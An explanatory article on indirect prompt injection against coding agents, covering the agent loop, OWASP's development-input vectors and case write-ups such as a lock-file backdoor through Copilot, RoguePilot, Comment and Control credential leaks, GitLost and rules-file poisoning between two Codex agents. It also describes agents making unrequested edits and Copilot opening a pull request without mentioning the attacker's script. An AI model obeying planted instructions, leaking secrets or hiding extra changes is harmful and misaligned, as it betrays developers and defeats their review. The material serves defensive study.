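# Indirect prompt injection through the inputs of software development: issues, review comments, documentation, logs and web pages

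## How can text that a coding agent reads change what it does?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes instructions into content, such as a web page or an email, that a model later reads while working for somebody else. If the model follows those instructions, the attacker has steered a system they never had access to.

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and acts on it with tools that edit files, run commands, fetch pages and post comments. Its inputs include issues (bug reports and feature requests), review comments, README files, changelogs, logs and web pages. Strangers can write many of these, so coding agents are an obvious target for indirect prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that any account on the code-hosting site GitHub can file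 an issue that a maintainer's agent will then read.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "fix issue #123", an example request from the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit. A stranger filed the issue, which describes a real bug that makes the program crash on dates with two-digit years. Further down, the issue also asks for a change to an unrelated file that lists who may sign in as an administrator. The developer wants the crash fixed and doesn't know about the second request.

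### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by assembling the context (all the text the model receives at one step), running the tools and enforcing permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own machine.

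The harness first joins several pieces of text into a context. These include the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the product's maker; any rules files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which hold the project's own standing instructions; and the user's request. Software converts the text into tokens, the numbered units that a model processes, and the model produces new tokens in response. These form either a final answer to the user or a tool call, for instance to print a file. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the context and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

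In Bolin's example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the README. The model calls a tool to read it, and the harness adds the file's contents to the context as tool output. The README's text, whoever wrote it, then appears a few entries after the user's request.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the first context as a concatenation. With S for the system prompt, R for rules files and similar add-on instructions, U for the user's request, and ⊕ for joining texts end to end, it is

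I₀ = S ⊕ R ⊕ U

Bolin's account supplies the later steps. If aₜ is what the model produces at step t, including its tool call, and oₜ is the output of that call, then

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ

and after two tool calls the model is working from

I₂ = S ⊕ R ⊕ U ⊕ a₀ ⊕ o₀ ⊕ a₁ ⊕ o₁

The developer wrote U, but a stranger may have written o₀ or o₁. All of this text forms one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its next step from all of it. Joining the texts does not preserve their provenance, the record of who wrote each part and how it arrived. The harness can label a passage as tool output, but the label also becomes part of the sequence.

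A planted instruction also stays in the context after the agent first reads it because, under the formula, each context contains all of the previous one. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which saves computation. An instruction that enters at the first tool call is therefore still present at the fortieth, and it remains when the developer moves on to another request. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once the conversation grows too long, which may remove the planted text or keep its gist.

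### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September of that year, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had published examples in which a passage submitted for translation made GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, do something else instead. Willison traced the problem to developers building products by joining a user's text to a prewritten prompt. An injection is direct when the attacker enters the instructions into the application themselves, as in Goodside's examples.

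Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, first described indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues considered an attacker who plants instructions in material that the application is likely to retrieve for another user. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built with GPT-4. They compared the processing of retrieved text to running untrusted code, because a model that treats the text as instructions is in effect executing a program that a stranger wrote. They also identified code in public repositories as a place from which instructions could reach a code-completion model.

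People often confuse indirect prompt injection, which harms the developer, with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to bypass its maker's restrictions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complained that developers who make this mistake tend to dismiss prompt injection because they don't see a model embarrassing its vendor as their problem.

### Why the model has no reliable marker

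Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into a database query, the visitor can type a piece of query language that changes what the query does. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

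In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for prompts. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. OpenAI had already offered a GPT-3 variant with one field for the instruction and another for the input, and text in the input field could still override the instruction.

Text that a coding agent reads can change what it does because a language model has no separate channel for commands. A database engine treats instructions differently from data, but a language model just predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

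The text a model receives can carry markers of its source. Codex, for example, attaches roles to the messages in its first context, which Bolin lists in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output arrives as its own type of item. Model makers train their models to give each role its proper weight, but nothing beyond that training enforces it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation between instructions and data and gives a way to estimate it from a model's outputs.

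In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the model. Next they put text that real users had written in 200 conversations inside tool labels. If only the label mattered, the probe should have classed nearly all of this text as tool output. Across four models, it gave "user" an average probability of 76–88% and "tool" a probability of no more than 20%. The label had some effect, but the style of the text had far more.

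Ye and colleagues then connected this reading to behaviour by having an agent summarise a web page that contained a planted command to leak a file. They varied the wording around the command but kept the command itself fixed. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2% of the time where the probe scored the command as least user-like, and 70% of the time where it scored the command as most user-like. These figures describe a mechanism, not the rate at which agents in general obey planted commands.

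Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may distinguish between roles better. They also argue that when current models resist an attack, it is mostly because they recognise its similarity to attacks seen in training, not because they notice where the text came from. That is plausible, but their measurements don't establish it. If they are right, a model should refuse a crude demand for passwords more easily than a polite request that looks like part of a bug fix.

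Even a perfect label showing where a piece of text came from would not tell a coding agent which of its instructions to follow. A developer who asks the agent to "fix issue #123" wants it to act on what the issue contains, such as steps for reproducing the crash and a description of the correct behaviour. These are, in effect, instructions from a stranger, and the agent could not do the job if it refused to be guided by them. It has to work out how much of the issue the developer meant it to act on, because the request doesn't specify this.

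### Issue #123 with no protection

Now suppose the agent has the developer's full permissions and the developer has turned on automatic acceptance, so no tool call waits for approval. According to OWASP, many developers work this way.

1. The harness joins the system prompt, the project's rules files and the words "fix issue #123". In this example the stranger has contributed nothing yet.
2. The model outputs a tool call to fetch the issue. The harness fetches it and appends the entire text, so the crash report and the request about administrators enter the context together.
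3. The model computes its next step. It may treat the crash report as the task and leave the other request alone, perhaps with a warning to the developer. No part of the harness guarantees this. Suppose that it takes both requests as parts of the job.
4. The model outputs an edit to the date-handling code and another to the list of administrators. The harness checks whether the agent may write to files in this project. It may, so both edits go through.
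5. The model calls for the test suite, which passes, because no test covers the list of administrators. The final message reports that the agent has fixed issue #123, which is true.

The developer can still catch the extra edit by reading every changed file. But according to OWASP, agents routinely edit files outside the requested change, such as tests or build settings, and reviewers who have the requested change in mind overlook them. OWASP considers this the most common review failure in work with coding agents. Because stray edits are routine, one does little to alert the developer to an injection. Reading the issue beforehand might not help either, since an issue can contain hidden text that the agent receives in the raw source but the web page does not display.

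The stranger never had access to the project and only wrote an issue. The developer's agent misread it, and the mistake did harm because the agent had permission to write project files. A chatbot that misread the same issue would have given a bad answer, which a person would still have had to act on. Bolin observes that an agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, with its closing message secondary. David C suggests estimating the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, an agent that can install packages, run commands and publish changes puts about as much at risk as a developer's compromised computer.

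### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy problem, long before language models. A privileged program ends up using its privilege for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

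Hardy argues that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and its own permission to write in the directory, and had no way to keep them apart. He does not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. He also does not think that teaching the compiler to recognise sensitive file names would have solved the problem. His remedy is to make each request carry its own authority, through a token (a "capability") that identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have had no such token for the billing file and so could not have directed output there.

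The agent working on issue #123 is in much the same position. The developer grants its permissions, but the stranger partly directs what it does, and the harness in the example checks only whether the agent may edit the file, not on whose behalf. The agent's case is worse because the stranger's wishes are mixed in with everything else in its context, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate item that an exact rule could cover. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what they can do rather than hoping that they will stop being confused.

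### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some attackers want to steal data rather than change anything. In June 2025 Willison named three conditions that are dangerous together: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then use that content to instruct the agent to send them the data.

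Willison's example was GitHub's official server for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data. Through this single connection, an agent could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that exposed the private data. Coding agents easily end up in this position because they work on private source code and there are many ways to send data out. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can leak data, even one that only loads an image. He also reports that vendors who fixed such holes in their products usually did so by blocking the route by which data could leave, without changing the model's tendency to follow instructions.

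An agent with no network connection cannot send the developer's keys to anybody, but cutting off access would not have stopped the attack in issue #123, which needed only untrusted content and permission to write a file. The agent can still add a name to the list of administrators, and the developer may then publish that change along with the bug fix.

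## Which development inputs does OWASP name, and who can write to each?

Filing an issue is only one way for a stranger to get text in front of a developer's agent. OWASP, best known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in different areas of software, also publishes cheat sheets, which are short guides for working developers. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, the source of the "fix issue #123" request, describes other ways. In the June 2026 version, Section 3, "Indirect Prompt Injection in the Development Loop", listed six "attack vectors".

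### The six vectors

The first inputs are issue bodies and pull request descriptions. Whoever proposes a change writes the pull request description to explain it to the people who decide whether to accept it. An agent reads the description when a developer asks for help reviewing or finishing the change.

OWASP also names pull request comments and review feedback. Reviewers usually comment on a change before a project accepts it, and its author then revises it. The author might give this work to an agent with a request to "address review feedback". OWASP warns that a malicious comment could lead the agent to modify unrelated files, weaken security controls or leak code. Malicious instructions are harder to recognize here than with "fix issue #123". If an issue about a crash on two-digit years also requests a change to the list of administrators, a careful model might detect that the change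 is unrelated. But reviewers can legitimately ask for almost anything, and the developer has just told the agent to do what the comments say.

An agent can read READMEs and other documentation from cloned repositories (copies of somebody else's project), dependencies (outside packages a project relies on) and documentation sites. OWASP is mainly concerned about text in this documentation that human readers cannot see.

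Error traces and log output are a less obvious route because the developer's own program produces them, but programs often quote their input. If the date-handling code from issue #123 rejects a badly formed date, the error message will probably include that date. If the date came from a form on a public website, an agent that reads the error output to find the fault also reads what a visitor typed.

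Changelogs and release notes list what changed between versions of a package. An agent might read them when a developer asks whether an upgrade is safe. The package's maintainers publish them, but many projects compile release notes automatically from the titles of accepted pull requests, so outside contributors may have written some of the lines.

The last vector is fetched web pages. OWASP mentions pages that somebody asked the agent to consult, but an agent with a search tool also chooses pages itself, which the developer may never have heard of.

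OWASP's threat model also lists the responses of MCP tools, which can combine text from several people. For example, GitHub's MCP server returns issues, so a response from a trustworthy server can include a stranger's text. OWASP separately warns that a malicious server could steal credentials through the arguments of tool calls or change a tool's definition after the developer has approved it.

OWASP also treats rules files separately, as "persistent steering". The harness loads a rules file at the start of every session, whereas an issue enters the context only when the agent fetches it. OWASP says that a malicious pull request or the agent itself could alter a rules file. An agent that obeyed a malicious issue could therefore write the attacker's instructions into the rules file, where they would affect later sessions even after the issue had left the context.

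Elsewhere, the sheet lists further inputs, including pull request titles and code, commit messages, tool descriptions and the output of other agents. A team that guarded only the six vectors would leave these inputs unguarded.

### Who writes, and whose agent reads

OWASP doesn't specify who can write to each input. Nakibly and Babo specify this for issues, pull requests, comments and READMEs on GitHub, and also identify whose agents read them. For the other inputs, who can write to them follows from how the text is produced.

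| Input | Who can write it | What makes the agent read it | Whose agent reads it | Does a person see the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue body | On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account | A request to fix or sort the issue, or a workflow that starts when it opens | The maintainers' | Not always: the web page omits hidden text |
| Pull request description | Any contributor, including a stranger | A request for a review, or an automatic review | The maintainers' | Not always, as for issues |
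| Pull request comments and review feedback | Anyone who can see the repository | A request to address the feedback, or an automatic workflow | The maintainers', or the contributor's if the contributor uses one to revise the change | Not always, as for issues |
| README and documentation | The project's maintainers, and contributors whose edits they accept | A request to use, install or explain the project | Visitors', and sometimes the maintainers' own | Depends on where the person reads it |
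| Error traces and logs | The authors of the program and its dependencies, and anyone whose input the program quotes | A request to find the cause of a failure | That of whoever is debugging | Usually, if they read the whole log |
| Changelogs and release notes | The dependency's maintainers, and contributors whose wording they reuse | A request to upgrade or compare versions | That of any project that uses the dependency | Depends on where the person reads it |
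| Fetched web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | A request to consult the page, or the agent's own search | That of anyone whose task leads to the page | Not always: the source can contain text that the browser doesn't show |
| MCP tool response | The server's operator, and the authors of any records it returns | A tool call by the model | That of anyone connected to the server | Only if the harness displays the full response |
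| Rules file | The maintainers, contributors whose edits they accept, and the agent | Nothing further: the harness loads it automatically | That of anyone who works in the project | Not always: it can contain invisible characters |

A project's README and its issues endanger different people. Maintainers write the README, and visitors' agents read it, for instance when a developer asks an assistant to add the library to their own software. An attack through a README harms the project's users and, as Nakibly and Babo observe, needs a maintainer willing to attack them. (A stranger could also submit a malicious edit, but a maintainer would have a chance to reject it.) Anyone can write an issue, and the maintainers' agents read it, so the likely victim is the project itself.

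The maintainers' agents also tend to have more valuable permissions. Nakibly and Babo note that agents working on GitHub commonly hold a token, a credential that can allow them to write to the repository. An outsider who files an issue has no such token but may be able to direct an agent that has one. Because of this confused deputy problem, Nakibly and Babo expected attacks to concentrate in issues, pull requests and comments.

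In the "fix issue #123" example, the developer chose to start the agent. Many projects also run CI agents, which are coding agents that start automatically in response to repository events. They run inside a continuous integration (CI) workflow, which builds and tests proposed changes, and might label new issues, look for duplicates or review pull requests. Opening an issue can be enough to start one, so a stranger may control both what the agent reads and when it runs.

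Whether a passage is an attack can depend on who wrote it as well as what it says. A project can configure its own agent to skip certain issues, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests.

The account that posted a text did not necessarily write all of it. Many projects supply a template with ready-made text for new issues. If Nakibly and Babo had not checked against these templates, they would have wrongly attributed 60% of the findings their classifiers had confirmed to the person who posted the item. Tools that update dependencies also often copy a package's release notes into the pull requests they open, so a description on one project can contain sentences written by another project's maintainers. A harness that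 recorded only which account opened the pull request would misattribute those sentences.

The hidden text in an issue is usually an HTML comment, a note in the page's source that GitHub's website never displays. Nakibly and Babo also list invisible characters and text in the same colour as the background. GitHub removes styling that would hide a passage in a README, but package registries, documentation sites and previews in code editors can apply it. A developer might therefore see a planted sentence on GitHub and miss it on the registry page for the same package.

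### The trust-boundary diagram

OWASP's diagram places the agent between the developer and the external content it reads: issues, pull requests, READMEs, dependencies and changelogs. OWASP notes that the agent often has full developer access, and that the developer may approve its actions or accept them automatically. The diagram also shows the model's provider, which receives code and context; MCP servers, which have access to files, the network and credentials; and the systems that test and release software, with their workflows, organisation-wide secrets and deployment access.

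The attack through issue #123 depended on both lines. The stranger's text reached the agent through "reads", and the developer's permissions allowed the agent to act on it by making an edit. A team can therefore reduce the risk by controlling what the agent takes in or by limiting what it may do.

OWASP's diagram marks trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. A trust boundary also needs a rule about what the incoming data may influence, and the diagram has none. For example, it does not show whether an issue may cause the agent to edit a file, install a package or open a network connection. The diagram's external content also leaves out logs and web pages, although OWASP includes both among the six vectors.

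### What OWASP recommends

In Section 3, OWASP advises developers to treat all repository content as untrusted when an agent processes it, to limit the context to what the task needs, and to use tools that clean or flag likely injections before the agent reads them. It also advises them to check the agent's output for unexpected changes and audit its actions after it has processed outside content.

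Developers should avoid letting an agent process issues, descriptions or comments from untrusted contributors without reviewing what it then does. They should not assume that text is safe because it appears somewhere familiar, such as a GitHub issue. They should also avoid giving agents unrestricted web access without egress controls, which limit where a program can connect or send data.

Much of this depends on somebody noticing the damage after the model has read the text, by checking the output, auditing the actions or reviewing what an agent did with a stranger's issue. OWASP's own account of how easily reviewers overlook stray edits gives reason to doubt that these checks will work reliably.

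The two lists also differ on whom to distrust. "All repository content" includes the maintainers' own README, while the warning about "untrusted contributors" implies that other contributors deserve more trust. OWASP does not say how to tell them apart. Distrusting everything is simpler, but the agent still has to act on some of the text to fix an issue. Sorting text by contributor doesn't help with logs, where the text may come from an anonymous visitor who typed a date into a form. Neither list mentions logs or changelogs by name.

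OWASP is more specific in other sections, where it recommends filtering the title, body, comments and code of a pull request before a CI agent receives them, keeping production secrets out of the agent's environment, and requiring approval before the agent can push commits or modify workflows. It also says that changes to rules files should get the same scrutiny as changes to CI pipelines, and that an agent should not edit its own rules without the developer's explicit approval. For agents on a developer's machine, OWASP suggests sandboxes (isolated environments), lists of permitted commands and short-lived credentials for the current task. Ordinary software can enforce several of these measures regardless of the model's output.

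OWASP may be moving toward more guidance of that kind. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that its Generative AI Security Project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, and said it would extend existing guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement".

### A warning, not a measurement

A model can read a planted instruction and ignore it, or warn the developer about it. Ye and colleagues found that the model's response depends largely on the wording around the instruction. OWASP's statement that issues, READMEs, logs and the other inputs "all become instructions when the agent reads them" is therefore too strong if taken literally. OWASP is also inconsistent. In Section 3 it says that an agent asked to fix a malicious issue follows the instructions inside, but it says only that comments, logs and web pages "can" influence the agent.

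The sentence makes more sense as a design assumption. A developer who cannot know whether the model will obey the next planted instruction should set the model's permissions as though it will. OWASP does not measure how often attacks occur or how often agents obey them, so the sheet is not evidence that most planted instructions succeed.

OWASP does not rank the six vectors. It lists issues first and web pages last but gives no reason for the order, so the list doesn't help a team decide which inputs to protect first. A team could reasonably start by asking how many people can write to each input and what the agent that reads it is allowed to do. By that test, a public issue that automatically starts a CI agent with access to secrets deserves attention before the changelog of a well-known package.

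### OWASP's ranked lists

OWASP's Top 10 lists rank risks by type of failure, not by input. The latest *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) released in August, again puts prompt injection first. The 2025 edition's entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, defines the indirect form as content from external sources, such as websites or files, that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways. This definition is broader than the usual one because it does not require an attacker, so a README that confused an agent by accident could qualify.

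Prompt injection ranks first mostly because of expert opinion. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security vendor Mend.io, a vote among practitioners made up 75% of the ranking and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP acknowledged prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti, another security company, takes the low counts to mean that defences are working.

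That may be true, but the counts would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims failed to notice them. A developer who never discovers the extra edit in issue #123 won't report it. For excessive agency, however, Mend.io reports that the vote and the incidents agreed. This risk, which OWASP defines as giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

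Mend.io adds that OWASP intends this list for a model that serves as one component of an application. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025), published that December, is for models that can use tools, keep a memory between sessions and affect other systems, as coding agents do. The agentic list's first category is Agent Goal Hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content changing an agent's objectives or decisions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* notes that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories.

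The categories don't always match the cheat sheet's inputs. *From Chatbot to Code Threat*, by the vendor Legit Security, places tampering with rules files under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, consistent with OWASP's decision to treat those files separately. OWASP puts the attack through GitHub's MCP server in the same category, but Nakibly and Babo describe it as starting from a malicious public issue, the first input in the cheat sheet. A team that checked only whether its MCP servers were genuine would have found nothing wrong with GitHub's.

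## How do issues, pull requests and review comments become attacks?

An issue on GitHub becomes an attack only when its text enters an agent's context. This happens when a person hands the issue to an agent, a repository event starts a CI agent, or an assistant fetches the thread through MCP. The route determines whether anyone sees the text before the agent does, and whose permissions the agent has.

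### Three routes into the context

A developer who types "fix issue #123" is using the first route. GitHub also lets maintainers assign an issue to Copilot, its coding agent, which then works on the problem by itself and opens a pull request. In both cases a person has picked the issue and probably read it, but a maintainer who has checked the opening post has seen only part of what the agent may read. According to *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, an agent fixing an issue also reads the comments, linked PDFs, websites that the issue refers to and the project's source code.

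On the second route, the agent starts automatically, without anyone picking the issue. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start a workflow when someone opens an issue or pull request or posts a comment, and the workflow can start an agent. Some products support both routes. Developers can ask Codex for a review by mentioning it in a comment, or turn on automatic reviews of every pull request, according to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*. If a workflow accepts mentions from anyone, a stranger can write both the malicious text and the comment that sets the agent to work on it.

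A tutorial that GitLab (2026) published in May shows the third route in normal use. A developer runs Codex in a terminal and connects it to GitLab's MCP server, so that Codex can fetch a bug report and write a fix that does what the report asks. This matters to a defender because the issue arrives as tool output in a session that may already hold the developer's files and credentials, and the developer may never have opened the issue in a browser. Willison's example of private code leaking through GitHub's MCP server followed this route.

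### What Markdown hides

People write issues, descriptions and comments on GitHub in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the site converts into a formatted page. Markdown also accepts HTML, the language of web pages, including the HTML comments that usually hold an issue's hidden text. Projects have a legitimate use for these hidden comments in issue templates, where they can explain what to write under each heading without cluttering the finished issue.

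An agent often receives the issue's source, which contains the hidden text. A maintainer could open the source too, but has no reason to if the issue looks ordinary.

By August 2025, GitHub was deleting HTML comments from text before passing it to Copilot's coding agent, according to Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, found that text in another HTML element still reached the model without appearing on the page. In February and April 2026, other researchers reported attacks on Copilot that used plain HTML comments. The February attack went through a different GitHub product, which may not have had the filter. The April attack was on the coding agent itself, and it's unclear why the filter didn't stop it. A team shouldn't assume that a filter in one product covers the others, or that it will still be there after an update.

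Hiding the text matters most when a person has to act before the agent starts, because a maintainer who noticed the planted instructions wouldn't assign the issue to the agent. If a workflow starts the agent automatically, the attacker doesn't have to fool anyone first, and several of the attacks below used text that any visitor could read.

### Trail of Bits: a backdoor that a person would have to approve

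Trail of Bits attacked Copilot's coding agent in a test repository it had set up with a small web application. The attack used an issue whose visible text asked for the application to support Spanish and French. A maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would have seen only that request.

Adding languages gave Copilot a legitimate reason to install a translation package and so change the project's lock file, a long, machine-written list of the exact packages a project uses and the addresses they come from. The hidden part of the issue led Copilot to run a script written by the attacker, which pointed one entry in the lock file at a doctored copy of a real package. Copilot then opened a pull request with the translations and the changed address, without mentioning the script. Once a maintainer merged the pull request and put the new version online, the attacker could run commands on the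 server.

Copilot could only propose the change, so a person had to approve it, but approval only protects a project from changes the reviewer reads. Trail of Bits chose the lock file because programmers rarely review changes to such files, and even more rarely check each address in them. In the issue #123 example, a careful reviewer could have wondered why a date fix changed the list of administrators. Here the reviewer would have expected the lock file to change.

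Copilot also worked behind a firewall that allowed connections only to certain domains. These included the domains where GitHub hosts its users' files, and anyone can put a file there.

Trail of Bits published one successful run, with a public issue and pull request, but no success rate. It didn't say which model Copilot was using or report any response from GitHub. The demonstration shows that the attack worked from start to finish in August 2025, but it tells us little about how a current model would treat the same issue.

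### RoguePilot: the issue takes the place of the user's request

RoguePilot, an attack that the cloud security company Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, didn't require a maintainer to assign an issue to Copilot or otherwise ask it to do anything. It used GitHub Codespaces, which gives a developer a ready-made workspace on GitHub's servers with Copilot built in. Developers can open a codespace from places such as a repository, a pull request or an issue. The Hacker News reported that when they opened one from an issue, GitHub automatically gave Copilot the issue's description as a prompt.

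The first context is I₀ = S ⊕ R ⊕ U, and a stranger's text normally arrives after it, as the output of a tool call. In RoguePilot, that text took the place of U, the user's own request. Even a model that perfectly identified the role of each passage would have gone wrong, because the harness had presented the stranger's text as the developer's request.

The attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment. The developer only had to open a workspace to look at a bug for the instructions to lead Copilot to open a pull request that the attacker had prepared, read an internal file through it and send a privileged GitHub token to an outside server. The attacker could have used that token to take over the repository.

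Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched the flaw after Orca reported it. The flaw was a mistake in one product's design, which presented an issue as something the user had said. A vendor can correct that without solving prompt injection in general.

### Comment and Control: three vendors, one pattern

Trail of Bits and Orca both attacked GitHub products, which leaves open whether GitHub had simply been careless. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on agents from three companies. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post. Guan began with Anthropic's agent, then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

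The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker sends orders to compromised machines and collects what they steal. Guan used GitHub for both purposes. He wrote instructions into a pull request or an issue, and the agent published the project's credentials on GitHub, where he could read them.

| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What started the agent | Where the credentials came out | What the vendor did |
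|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | Opening the pull request | A comment on the pull request, as a "security finding", and the workflow's log | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10; blocked the program Guan had used; added warnings to the documentation; paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title of an issue and comments on it | The issue and its comments | A public comment on the issue | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
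| Copilot's coding agent (GitHub) | An HTML comment in an issue | A maintainer who assigned the issue | A file in Copilot's pull request | Closed the report as a known issue, reopened it after Guan sent more evidence, and paid $500 |

The first two agents needed no help from the victim. Guan considers this the main difference from ordinary indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants text and waits for somebody to ask an agent about it. However, by default, GitHub Actions does not give secrets to workflows started by a stranger's pull request from a fork (the stranger's own copy of the project). The attack through a pull request title therefore threatens projects that have chosen to give these workflows secrets. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't count them.

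Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed sensitive values from the part of the system where the agent ran commands, scanned its commits for credentials and limited its network connections. Guan got past all three and recovered four credentials. Willison had observed that vendors usually fix such holes by blocking the route by which data leaves. That is difficult when the agent needs the same route to deliver its work. The network limit could hardly have stopped Guan, because Copilot has to send code to GitHub and the stolen credentials left the same way.

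Anthropic told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which in effect leaves the precautions to whoever installs it. Guan also objected to Anthropic's fix, which blocked one program, because other programs could obtain the same information. He recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and blocking the rest. GitHub called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. In March, it had already published plans for Actions that included narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

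Users may not have heard about this. None of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE identifier (the catalogue number that security tools use to recognise a known flaw), according to highload.tech's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by The Register. Guan told The Register that he knew of users still running a vulnerable version.

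### GitLost: reading in one place and writing in another

The GitLost attack, which the security company Noma disclosed on 6 July 2026, leaked private files through an agent whose permissions could each seem reasonable on its own. In *GitLost*, Levi tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new service in which teams describe a job in ordinary language and an agent backed by Claude or Copilot carries it out.

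The workflow in his test started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. A team might well want this access so the agent can answer questions about related projects.

Levi filed an issue in a public repository and wrote it to look like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched README files from the public repository and a private one, then posted them in a public comment. According to Levi, an attacker would need no credentials, access to the organisation or coding skills to do the same.

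This attack met all three of Willison's conditions: private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out. The data left through a comment box, which a team might not think of as a network connection. Either permission alone would have been much less dangerous, because the agent had to read private repositories to get the files and post in public to reveal them.

GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi tried several variations of the request and found a wording that got past them. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that phrasing strongly affects whether a model follows an instruction.

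Noma describes GitLost as a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows. GitHub's guardrails did fail, but the attack also depended on a workflow with access to private repositories. Levi ran it against repositories in his own research account. An organisation whose agents can read only the repository they work in would not be exposed to this leak.

### Novee: one agent writes the next agent's rules

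A team might respond by splitting the work between two agents, so that the one that reads a stranger's text has no valuable permissions and the one with those permissions never reads the text. OpenAI had done something like this in its Codex repository. In a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for security testing, showed how that setup failed.

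OpenAI's workflow looked for duplicate issues. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a detailed set of notes on the talk, describes the steps:

1. A stranger opened an issue, and a first Codex agent read and classified it. OpenAI expected malicious text at this point and gave the agent strict instructions and no access to the GitHub token.
2. Ordinary software checked the classification. It did not involve a model, so the attacker could not persuade it of anything.
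3. A second Codex agent, which did hold a GitHub token, applied the label.

The first agent followed the issue's instructions and left an AGENTS.md file in the directory where both agents worked. Its classification was good, so it passed the check. The harness then started the second agent and loaded AGENTS.md as the project's standing instructions, as it would any rules file. In terms of the formula, the stranger's text entered the first agent's context as an issue and the second agent's as R. According to the notes, the first agent had no tools, but it was evidently able to write to the shared directory.

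OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files it protects. It had been less concerned about an earlier report, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, in which a malicious software package wrote the same kind of file. OpenAI concluded that this added little to the risk of having installed a malicious package. That was reasonable because the attacker was already running code inside the project, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to Meged's attack, in which the attacker started with only an issue.

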